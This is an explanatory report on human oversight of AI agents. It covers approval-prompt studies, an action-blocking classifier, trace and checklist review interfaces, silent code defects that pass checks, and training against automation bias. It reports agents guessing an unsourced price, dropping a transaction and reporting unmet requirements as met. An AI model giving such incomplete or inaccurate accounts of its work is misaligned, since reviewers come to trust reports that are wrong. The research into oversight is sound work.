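The largest experiment involved Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one in one approval prompt. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

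143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its classifier, a program that screens an agent's actions and blocks those likely to be destructive or irreversible. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and let through 6 that testers had rejected.

By these figures, the testers would also have added little to the classifier. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

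Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue probably explains at least part of this drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. It is also unclear whether the testers had become worse at recognising danger or just less ready to reject anything.

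The testers' false alarm rate would help separate these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report it. In everyday use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at that rate, their overall catch rate of 13.6% would give a d′ of about 0.8, which is weak but better than chance. Their catch rate of 5% late in a session would give a d′ of about 0.2, meaning they approved harmful prompts almost as often as harmless ones. If they rejected 10% of harmless prompts, even their overall performance would be little better than chance.

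The comparison with the classifier has the same gap. The experiment measured how many dangerous commands each side stopped but not how much harmless work it held up, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The classifier is more selective than that, since Gusto, one of the companies that use it, sees a block in about 10% of its sessions.

The testers may have been less careless than they looked, because they were not working on their own code and lost nothing by approving the deletion of someone else's practice files. Developers with a real project have more at stake and know which files matter. But other conditions made the task easier than real review, since the command was clearly dangerous and the testers knew that someone was judging their work.

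Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result. It published the figures in August 2026, when it announced that new sessions on most of its individual and team plans would use the classifier by default instead of asking the user. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Its engineers had built the classifier to stop destructive and irreversible actions, and commands picked for being clearly dangerous tend to be of that kind. This could have widened the gap between the classifier and the testers, but it does much less to explain why 910 people approved such a command. With so many testers, chance would move the catch rate by only about two percentage points either way, and reviewers who caught three times as many commands would still have approved most of them.

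### Editing the plan and approving each step

Testers who answer prompts have no say in what the agent sets out to do. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examined whether people get better results when they take part in the agent's work. The researchers recruited 248 people through Prolific, an online platform, and gave them an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5, an older language model. The assistant handled six simulated everyday tasks: a currency exchange, a credit card payment, a television repair, an alarm, a flight booking and a trip to Japan. For each task, it wrote a plan and then carried out the plan step by step.

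The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One only watched, one could edit the plan, one could approve or replace each action, and one could do both. Everyone earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

Three of the six original plans had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to the right outcome. The 127 people who could not edit plans all judged the same six, so their answers are the easiest to compare. Averaged over the tasks, about 13% of them distrusted the flawed plans and about 13% distrusted the good ones. If distrust counts as rejection, their catch rate was no higher than their false alarm rate, so they told flawed plans from good ones no better than someone who approved every plan.

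However, a flaw in a plan did not always lead to a bad result. When the assistant worked alone from a flawed plan, it still paid the credit card correctly 78% of the time, so people who trusted the payment plan were usually right about the outcome, even if they had overlooked a flaw. Good plans also failed often. When the assistant worked alone from a good plan for the trip to Japan, it got the trip right only 6% of the time. Across the whole experiment, the final result was wrong in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan was of the highest quality.

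The currency exchange shows a further limit of approving actions one at a time. The customer wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The assistant put both transactions into one step of the plan, but the software turned each main step into a single action, so one transaction was lost. None of the 127 people who could not edit the plan got the right result, although half of them could check and replace every action. Approval prompts cover actions that the agent proposes, and the assistant never proposed the missing transaction. People who could edit the plan could have split the step in two, and a tutorial had explained why this mattered. But only 10% of those who could edit just the plan, and 13% of those who could also replace actions, ended with both transactions.

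Human involvement also lowered success on the alarm task, where the plan was already correct. The assistant succeeded 95% of the time when nobody intervened, but 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions. A buyer who rewrites a sound order can turn it into a bad one, whereas sending it back causes a delay.

Control over the actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The assistant tended to choose an itinerary that did not fit the request, and people who could overrule it raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, the assistant succeeded 54% of the time alone and 56% of the time when people controlled both the plan and the actions, a difference well within the range of chance. People with both kinds of control also found the work more demanding. One participant said that planning was hard and that they had mostly left the default plans alone because "they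 looked fine".

Today's agents are far better than GPT-3.5 at turning a plan into actions, so the success rates are out of date. People's difficulty in telling flawed plans from good ones depends more on how the plans are written. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but its plans are at least as tidy.

### A guessed ticket price

Much of an orchestrator's review begins after the agent has finished. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of review with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that works in a web browser and shows the user a detailed trace. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who were already familiar with AI agents.

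The researchers first asked people to run three tasks at once. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare ticket prices. These numbers reflect the combined work of the person and the agent, so they don't measure how often people caught the agent's mistakes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent had put three items in the cart, according to the trace, but the cart in the browser held two.

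The ticket question asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets if it went four times a year. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for the five-year-old and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

Some invented prices show why the estimate is easy to miss. Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, a ticket for the five-year-old costs $30, the two-year-old gets in free, and annual passes for the family cost $300. The agent finds every price except the $30 and fills in $20. Its calculation then looks like this:

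1. Two adults at $40 and one child at $20 make $100 a visit.
2. Four visits cost $400.
3. The passes cost $300, so the family saves $100.

The true cost of four visits is $440, and the family would save $140. A reader who checks the method will find nothing wrong, because she would have done it the same way. The arithmetic is also correct, so a calculator doesn't help, and $20 is a believable price for a child's ticket. She can find the error only by asking where each number came from and discovering that one has no source.

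The real task contained other assumptions that were even harder to see. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents can get a separate price. Only two people found this out, one because the agent asked and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In such a case, every number in the calculation is correct, but the total is for a different family. The researchers did not count these choices as errors unless the participant had asked for something else, so the ten failures had other causes.

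Some participants noticed a warning sign but went ahead anyway. One remarked that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and that this defeated the purpose, but then decided to trust it. This person had already noticed the problem, so paying closer attention would not have helped.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested whether a shorter display would make errors easier to find. They showed people finished answers, two thirds of them wrong, in one of three formats, with the full trace also available. The formats were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linking each claim to a screenshot, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Of twelve correct answers, they failed to accept one with the flowchart, two with the linked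 text and none with the checklist, so the checklist's better result was not merely due to people rejecting more answers.

This is only weak evidence for the checklist, because each format had its own questions, which may have differed in difficulty, and the percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. People also spent longest with the checklist, about nine minutes on each wrong answer compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the linked text. The reasons they gave are more informative. Half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable, as a reader of the ticket calculation might. Others accepted answers because evidence was present, without checking whether it supported them.

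In the last study, the researchers combined the checklist, the linked screenshots and the trace in one interface and compared it with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with free use of a browser and about five minutes per answer. They were correct in 35 of 48 judgments (73%) with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 (77%) with the combined interface.

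Calculations from the published averages show that the two extra correct judgments came from eliminating false alarms. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface, but they raised two false alarms with the old one and none with the new one.

People who missed an error were more confident in their judgments with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. Those who found an error took 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271. With so few people, both effects are uncertain, and the plausible range for the time saving includes zero. The higher confidence may come from the green tick beside each requirement. The researchers added the ticks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. Reviewers with such a display could sound more certain to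 their managers without catching more errors.

### Code that passes its checks

Software is well suited to testing review because defects in code are relatively easy to establish. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. Two of the agent's solutions were correct. Two failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. The other two each had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

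Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they submitted defective code. On average, they spent 10.8 minutes on a task when they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Some of the extra time went to making the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower review would have caught more defects.

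People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better guide to how well they had checked than their confidence was. Of the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the task where they caught it, and only one rated themselves less thorough. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's reviews on different tasks. Participants who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than those who gave themselves low ratings, so a manager could not use the ratings to pick the best reviewer.

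Programming skill made a considerable difference. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The participants rated their own skill, and the groups at either end had only six and seven members, so the exact figures mean little. Experience with AI agents had no detectable connection with success. These results support the view that reviewers need to know the subject, but not the hope that people become good reviewers simply by using agents a lot.

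The difficulty of the defect mattered even more. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in one task, which dealt with billing, and 8% in another. A single catch rate for programmers who review agents would therefore be misleading, because it would depend on which defects the researchers chose.

Participants improved from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first three solutions had performed. Seeing the results may have taught them to check more closely, but every participant saw the results, so practice with the tasks is an equally good explanation. Their average confidence hardly changed.

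Participants seemed to be more alert for a short time after a visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task that had failed its check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Those 11 cases come from six people, and over the whole experiment participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern holds in a larger sample, one correct solution is enough to undo the effect of a visible failure.

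The researchers did not report how often participants broke correct code, so the study has no equivalent of a false alarm rate. It also counts a defect as resolved only if the participant repaired it, so it does not distinguish people who noticed a defect but failed to fix it from people who missed it. At work, someone who noticed a defect but could not fix it could still have rejected the code and asked for help.

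### When the AI only gives advice

Long before agents became common, researchers studied people who receive a suggestion from an AI system and then make the decision themselves. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to the detection of fake reviews. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision.

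The three researchers expressed the results as Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a plausible range from −0.39 to −0.07).

For a company that already has an agent and is considering adding a reviewer, the relevant comparison is between the AI with a person and the AI alone. When the AI was better at the task than the person, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination outperformed both, with a gain of 0.46 over the person alone.

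Two tasks from one research project illustrate the pattern. The AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, worse than the AI alone. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI scored 73% and people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. This is consistent with the results of the more skilled programmers. If it is right, a buyer who knows carton prices would review an agent's work better than one who is merely sceptical.

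Results also depended on the type of task. When people had to choose between set options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When they had to create something, such as text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, though this rests on only 34 of the 370 results and could be due to chance. Approving an order is a choice between options. Drafting a plan with an agent is closer to creation, but people who edited plans for the GPT-3.5 assistant did not, on average, improve them. The AI's explanations and statements of confidence made no reliable difference across the experiments, which fits the disappointing catch rate with Magentic-UI's improved interface.

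These experiments probably overstate how well people can review an agent's work. A person who sorts pictures of birds has the evidence in front of her and can form her own opinion, but the reviewer of an agent often sees only a conclusion, and the evidence may be spread over dozens of websites. The experiments probably also understate the value of review, because accuracy measures usually give every mistake the same weight and so don't reflect the added benefit of stopping the most damaging ones.

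More recent work suggests that the losses may be only partly due to a fixed human weakness. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment lasted one session, contained about 30 cases, offered no practice and never told participants whether their decisions were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. In experiments like these, people have little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

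People and AI working together did somewhat better in the experiments with feedback, and the difference was clearest when the AI also explained its suggestions. With explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better than the better of the two alone, although the plausible range includes a small loss. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 worse. An explanation may make any suggestion seem right until people have seen a few convincing explanations lead to wrong answers.

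This evidence is only correlational. None of the experiments gave feedback to one group and withheld it from another, and those that provided feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the study characteristics from the original meta-analysis, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also point out that people learn little from late or unreliable feedback. Reviewers of agents seldom get prompt, reliable feedback on real errors, but a company can reveal seeded errors to them on the same day.

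### Experts who review their own projects

The experiments on agents produced very different catch rates, and the conditions under which people worked explain a good deal of the variation.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of items with errors | Errors caught | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, approval prompts | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 14% | Not reported |
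| He and colleagues, plans that people could not edit | 127 people from an online platform | 50% | 13% (distrusted the plan) | 13% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three formats | 12 technology employees | 67% | 39% to 65% | 0% to 17% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, old and new interface | 12 technology employees | 50% | 54% with both | 8% and 0% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, code that passed its checks | 36 programmers | 50% | 39% (found and repaired) | Not reported |

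People caught about half of the errors when judging correctness was their only job, they had several minutes for each item and half the answers were wrong. They caught about one in seven when a single dangerous prompt interrupted other work. An orchestrator's work is more like the second situation, especially if her agents are reliable. Since people miss more errors when errors are rare, the detection rates in the Microsoft studies are probably higher than the same people would achieve at work.

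But none of these reviewers was checking a project of her own. The programmers had read the requirements minutes before, whereas the owner of a program may have written them. A parent who bought tickets last summer would question a price of $20 for a child. Someone who will have to explain a deleted database to her customers has more reason than a paid tester to read the prompt. These differences should raise the catch rate, but months of good experience with the same agent, pressure to finish, and a long series of safe prompts should lower it. The experiments don't show how these influences combine, so nobody can derive an expert's catch rate from the testers' 14% or the advanced programmers' 57%.

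Dhanorkar and colleagues consider it a weakness of the whole field that controlled studies of AI oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, while much of the remaining literature is conceptual. The advantage of an artificial task is that researchers know the right answer. In a real project, the person best able to judge whether the agent made a mistake is often the reviewer they want to test.

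Some of the findings should still apply to experts. If the agent forgets a transaction, an expert will not see an approval prompt for it either. She may know that something is missing, but she has to look beyond the prompt to see it. An expert who reads only the summary also cannot tell that the agent guessed a price without a source, unless she knows the price. Confidence was a poor guide to success in the experiments, so an expert's assurance that she checks everything properly is weak evidence that she does.

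A company could use the method of the largest experiment on experts at work with little risk. It could change the text of an occasional approval prompt, as the vendor did, and hold the real action until the reviewer answers. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, so the test would take several months. Reports and code are harder to test this way, because a planted error has to stay in the document while the reviewer works on it, and someone must make sure to remove it before anyone relies on the result.

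## Whether critical-thinking instruction carries over to new tasks

Companies hope that a course in critical thinking will raise catch rates like these. Researchers have tested such courses since the 1930s, mostly on school pupils and students, and more recently on amateur forecasters. None of the participants reviewed an AI agent's work. A company can learn something about its reviewers from these trials only if people apply what they learn on a course to tasks that look quite different.

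### Skill, habit and knowledge

Much of this research relies on a definition of critical thinking that a panel of experts wrote for the American Philosophical Association in 1990. The panel described it as purposeful, self-regulating judgment and divided it into skills and dispositions. The skills include interpreting information, evaluating arguments and drawing conclusions. The dispositions are habits such as asking questions, looking for relevant facts and being willing to reconsider. A person can have the skills without being inclined to use them. The panel also expected a good critical thinker to be well informed, so subject knowledge matters too.

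The buyer with the faulty carton order could benefit from the habit of opening suppliers' quotes, the skill to work out a price per carton, and knowledge of what cartons cost.

Transfer is the use of a trained skill on tasks that differ from those in the training. Psychologists call it near transfer when a buyer who practised on carton quotes finds a pack-size error in a quote for envelopes. They call it far transfer when, three months later and without being reminded of the course, she questions an agent's summary of a contract. The new task can differ in subject, format or setting, and a skill that carries over to a new subject may still fade with time.

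### Four results a course can have

A company can judge a course by whether people liked it, what they know afterwards, what they do differently, or how many errors they catch. Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure, and the number of errors caught is the hardest. A gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the next.

| Result | How a company could measure it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
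| Satisfaction | Participants rate the course | They enjoyed it but learned little |
| Test knowledge | Participants identify a bias in a written example | They don't notice it in their own work |
| Changed behaviour | Buyers open more of the suppliers' quotes | They open the wrong quotes or overlook the error |
| Errors caught | Buyers reject more seeded errors | They also reject more sound orders |

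The buyer in the earlier example catches 20% of pack-size errors because she opens only one quote in five. After a course, she opens two in five, but she has no more time than before, so she skims and now recognises only half of the errors in the quotes she opens. Her catch rate is still 20%, even though she opens more quotes, as the trainer wanted.

### What classroom experiments found

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues (2015), who collected 867 results from research up to 2009. They discarded results without a separate comparison group and those from tests of unknown quality, which left 341. On average, students taught critical thinking scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on general tests of it than students who were not. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), a summary for teachers from the Technical University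 of Munich, translates this into a chance of about 60% that a trained student outscores an untrained one, compared with 50% if the instruction had no effect.

Results varied widely around the average. In almost a quarter of the 341 comparisons, the trained group did worse than the other group, and Abrami and colleagues could not explain why.

Teaching methods made some difference. Working on realistic problems had an average effect of 0.25, and discussion had an average effect of 0.23. Courses that combined both with individual mentoring averaged 0.57, but that figure comes from only 19 results. Courses that taught general principles and also applied them to a subject averaged 0.38, compared with 0.26 for general principles alone, but this difference could be due to chance. Courses of two days or less did surprisingly well, which could also be due to chance.

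There is little evidence on working adults. Graduate students and adults together account for 17 of the 341 results, with an average effect of 0.21. Clearing House Unterricht marks this average as statistically significant in its table of results, but Abrami and colleagues say this is the only group for which the effect could be zero.

Employees with degrees may also have less to gain from critical-thinking training. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), another meta-analysis, found that critical-thinking skills and dispositions improve substantially over a normal college education, but that curriculum-wide efforts to teach them do not necessarily add lasting gains.

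The tests are very different from review work. In a typical standardised test, students read a short passage and judge whether a conclusion follows from it. The passage contains everything they need, and they know from the question that something needs checking. In a test of this kind built on the carton order, buyers would see the supplier's quote next to the agent's spreadsheet and judge whether the two agree. Most would probably get that right without a course. At work, the quote is in another file and nobody prompts the buyer to compare it with the spreadsheet.

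Clearing House Unterricht singles out one experiment that comes closer to what employers want, because it taught people to ask critical questions. More than 900 pupils in their last years of school took the same computer-based chemistry lessons, but some first learned a scheme for classifying and constructing questions. The trained pupils did far better when they later had to examine claims on topics such as a chocolate diet. However, the test instructions asked them to examine the claims critically, so the test measured how well they could question a claim on request, whereas a reviewer has to do so unprompted.

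### Can people think critically about what they don't know?

In *Critical Thinking*, the cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham argues that the processes of thinking are closely tied to what a person is thinking about. A student who is often told to look at an issue from several perspectives will learn that she should, but if she knows little about the issue, she can't think of the other perspectives. Similarly, a reviewer can learn to ask "what could be wrong with this code?" and have no answer because she has never seen the library it uses fail.

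People who reason well in one field often reason no better than most people in others. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, point out that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. They also cite research in which philosophers trained in logic judged similar moral dilemmas as inconsistently as academics without that training. People often fail to notice that a new problem has the same structure as one they know how to solve.

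Abrami and colleagues found a similar pattern. The average effect was 0.57 when the test concerned the subject of the course, almost twice the effect on general tests. Part of that gap arises because many of the subject tests were not standardised. The effect on standardised subject tests was 0.40.

Those who believe in general critical thinking can reply that 0.30 on a general test is still a gain, and that Willingham's argument does not explain it if the argument is that thinking skills never transfer to other subjects. Students who take statistics courses also use statistical reasoning more often in everyday problems unrelated to the course, although this takes months of teaching.

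The two positions are closer than they appear. In *How to teach critical thinking*, Willingham (2019) accepts that explicit instruction in critical-thinking skills works and calls only the evidence on transfer mixed. Edward Glaser, who ran one of the earliest experiments, suggested in 1941 a view that might reconcile them. He thought that the attitude of wanting evidence for beliefs carries over most readily, while skill in reasoning is limited by knowledge of the subject. If he was right, a general course could get the buyer to open more quotes but would not help her see what is wrong with them.

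### A detective game and a racing team

General tests cannot show whether people behave differently after training, so some researchers have measured the decisions people make. Morewedge and colleagues tried to reduce several biases with a single training session. One was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. A reviewer would show this bias if they expected the agent to be right and read the trace for signs that it was.

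In two experiments in Pittsburgh, 481 people completed a training session and 388 of them also took a test two or three months later. Participants were randomly assigned to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. The video explained three biases and how to counter them. In the game, players acted as amateur detectives and made decisions that tended to bring out the biases. After each level, they saw how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems.

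Both the game and the video reduced biased answers, and much of the improvement lasted until the final test. On that test in the first experiment, people who had played the game scored 1.11 standard deviations better than before training, and people who had watched the video scored 0.66 better. For confirmation bias alone, the improvements were 0.58 and 0.26.

The same experiment shows that people can know more about biases without being less biased themselves. On a 100-point test of recognising the biases and telling them apart, video viewers' scores rose from 35 to 69 immediately after the session, while players' scores rose only from 36 to 59. Yet the players' own answers were less biased than the viewers', so an employer who relied on an end-of-course quiz would have chosen the less effective training.

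It is misleading to compare these effects with the apparently much smaller ones in the classroom research, because Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores and had no group that took the tests without training. Some of the improvement may come from having seen similar questions before. Players also improved on forms of confirmation bias that the game had not covered, and two months later that improvement was at least as large as on the forms it had covered. The lesson may have carried over, or practice with the test may have raised scores on all the forms. Several of the researchers had helped to make the game, although independent analysts checked their results.

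A later trial addressed some of these problems. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, offered the game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. The students also solved a business case in a separate course, with different teachers and no mention of the game. Each played the head of a motor-racing team deciding whether to start a race on a cold day, when withdrawing would be expensive but an engine failure would be worse.

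The case included one graph of the temperatures at which engines had failed and another of the temperatures at which they had not. The failures alone show no clear pattern. Only a student who compares both graphs can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold. The task resembles the carton order in that the favoured option looks good until the decision maker checks a second piece of evidence.

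Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The printed version of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports this as a 29% reduction, but the abstract on the journal's website gives 19%, which is what the two percentages imply. With groups of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 24 percentage points. The effect was not clearly weaker among students who had played six or seven weeks earlier than among those who had played 11 days earlier.

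This is good evidence of transfer by the standards of the field, because the case differed from the game in subject, format and setting, and nothing reminded the students of their training. It is weaker evidence that the game caused the improvement, because the students chose their own training sessions, and keener or more careful students may have signed up for earlier ones. Sellier and colleagues checked for this by comparing only students who played within a few days before or after the case. The difference was, if anything, larger, and it also remained after they took grades into account. However, they had not registered their analysis in advance, and the result comes from a single case at one school.

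Withdrawing was always the right answer, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in review. No student received a version in which the engine was safe, so the trial has no false alarm rate. The game may have taught students to find the danger in the graphs or made them more cautious about everything. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, but not reliably more against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature in their written answers, although it was the key to the problem, and they were less confident. Sellier and colleagues argue that the effect was not mere caution because confidence did not account for it, but a person can become more cautious without reporting less confidence. Most of the trained students still chose to race.

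### An hour of training for forecasters

Forecasting gives a fairer test, because a forecaster who just becomes more cautious or more pessimistic will not score better for long. In *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), volunteers predicted political and economic events in four yearly tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. A typical question was whether Russia would test a certain missile by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to either no training or a training module lasting less than an hour. Each year's analysis included between 213 and 399 people, all of whom had answered more than 30 questions.

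The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, combine independent estimates, revise forecasts when new evidence arrived and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters were 6% to 12% more accurate in each of the four years.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between the forecast and what happened. For a question with two possible answers, somebody who gives the correct answer a probability of p gets a score of

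2 × (1 − p)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, a fifty-fifty guess 0.5 and a wrong answer given with complete certainty 2. In the first year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and those with the probability training 0.38. On questions with two possible answers, this equals the difference between always giving the correct answer a 54% chance and always giving it 56%. The gain is small in practical terms, but because forecasters' scores did not differ much from one another, it amounts to about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations.

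In the first year, a third group took a course that resembled the training intelligence analysts already get. It taught people to question their views, imagine the best and worst cases, and explore their assumptions. The group's scores improved by 11%, about as much as the probability group's. This result is encouraging because, of the courses tested, this one is closest to what companies mean by critical thinking. But it also taught rules for keeping probabilities consistent, and the forecasters were volunteers rather than working analysts.

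In the last year, trained forecasters could mark which of the taught principles they had used. Forecasts that started from comparable past events were the most accurate. Using the principles about political actors and institutions was not associated with greater accuracy. Forecasters chose which principles to apply to each question, so these results do not establish that any one principle caused the gain.

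Knowledge mattered in these tournaments as well as training. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) lists political knowledge, cognitive ability and open-mindedness among the characteristics of accurate forecasters, along with the time they spent thinking and how often they updated their forecasts. Knowledge may be less useful without feedback. In earlier research by Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament researchers, people predicting outside their speciality were as accurate as the specialists, who had seldom received prompt and clear feedback. Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself make forecasters better.

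### What this would predict for reviewers

Any prediction about people who review AI agents is an inference from these trials. The reviewers most likely to benefit from training are those who have access to the evidence but stop looking too soon. In the aquarium task described earlier, one participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website but still trusted the agent. Training against confirmation bias targets this mistake. It might also lead a reviewer to ask where each ticket price came from and find the one the agent had guessed.

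A general course will probably help a reviewer less if she doesn't know the subject. A reviewer who cannot read code will not find a defect in it by considering the opposite. The habit of starting from comparable cases is easier to teach than ten years of experience, and it could help in purchasing, where a buyer can look up what the company paid for cartons last year.

The trials give little reason to expect that critical-thinking training will improve how people review approval prompts. The students in Paris had a whole class period to make one important decision, and the forecasters spent about four hours a week on questions they had chosen themselves. Neither group had to find one dangerous item after fifty harmless ones, a task in which reviewers may stop reading the prompts and so fail to apply what they learned.

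The missing false alarm rate would matter most there. If the racing result came entirely from caution, training made people reject about 19% of what they would otherwise have accepted. With the same change, the reviewer from the earlier example, who stops one or two of the ten dangerous actions in 1,000 prompts, would stop about three. She would also reject about 210 harmless actions instead of 29.

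## Trials of training people to check automation and AI

Critical-thinking courses teach people to question claims of every kind, but psychologists have also tested training meant specifically to get people to check what a machine tells them. The trials described here date from roughly 2000 to 2010 and placed students in simulated cockpits and control rooms, where an automated aid announced problems and recommended a response. The aid was far simpler than an AI agent, but the students were in a similar position to someone who answers approval prompts. They had other work to do, the aid was usually right, and they could check it against other instruments with some effort.

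### What the training has to preserve

In an experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention, and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half had an aid that announced these events and which button to press. Skitka told this half that the gauges and map were always right but the aid could be wrong.

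Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events on average, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed 3.9 of the six wrong directives, although the gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. But on the other 88 events, they responded correctly 83 times, compared with 72 times for students without it.

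With the aid, users therefore gained about 11 correct responses and lost about 6, a net gain of 5. Good training would recover some of the lost responses while keeping all the gains. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) calls this appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow the system where it is more capable than they are and trust themselves where it is less capable. A course that taught the students to ignore the aid would have removed all their commission errors but left them worse off overall.

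The students pressed the buttons the aid named even though they did not think it was infallible. On average, they estimated that 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They underestimated its accuracy, at least when asked afterwards, so a warning that machines make mistakes would have added little to what they already believed. The students who made the most errors tended to be those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges.

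### Warning people about automation bias

Skitka then tried a more specific warning in the same simulation. The 144 students formed 96 crews, 48 of one person and 48 of two. Some crews were told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and others that they must. A third group was also told that they must, and received an explanation of automation bias that covered commission and omission errors and how to avoid each. Every crew then faced six wrong directives and six events that the aid failed to announce.

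| Instructions | Wrong directives followed (of 6) | Share of wrong directives resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Crews can check | 3.84 | 36% |
| Crews must check | 3.31 | 45% |
| Crews must check, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 | 57% |

The explanation cut commission errors by a third compared with the ordinary instructions. Skitka concludes that explaining the errors works and that simply ordering people to check does not. Her averages support the claim about explaining better than the claim about ordering, and the order to check may have achieved part of the same effect. If each version went to 32 crews, the difference between the explanation and the ordinary instructions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1 directives, so it is probably real. The difference between the explanation and the order to check could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 1.7 directives. Skitka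 reports that this difference was also statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with how widely the crews' scores varied.

None of the instructions reduced omission errors, and crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. The explanation lowered the combined total for both kinds of error by a little over a fifth, from about 5.7 to 4.4 out of 12. A second crew member made no difference to either kind.

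Training probably affected the two kinds of error differently because a directive reminds a trained person to check the gauge. If there is a problem but the aid gives no directive, nothing prompts a check, and only someone who keeps looking at the gauges will notice. Similarly, a buyer who has attended a talk on automation bias may check the prices in an agent's order but fail to notice that the agent never asked the fourth supplier for a quote.

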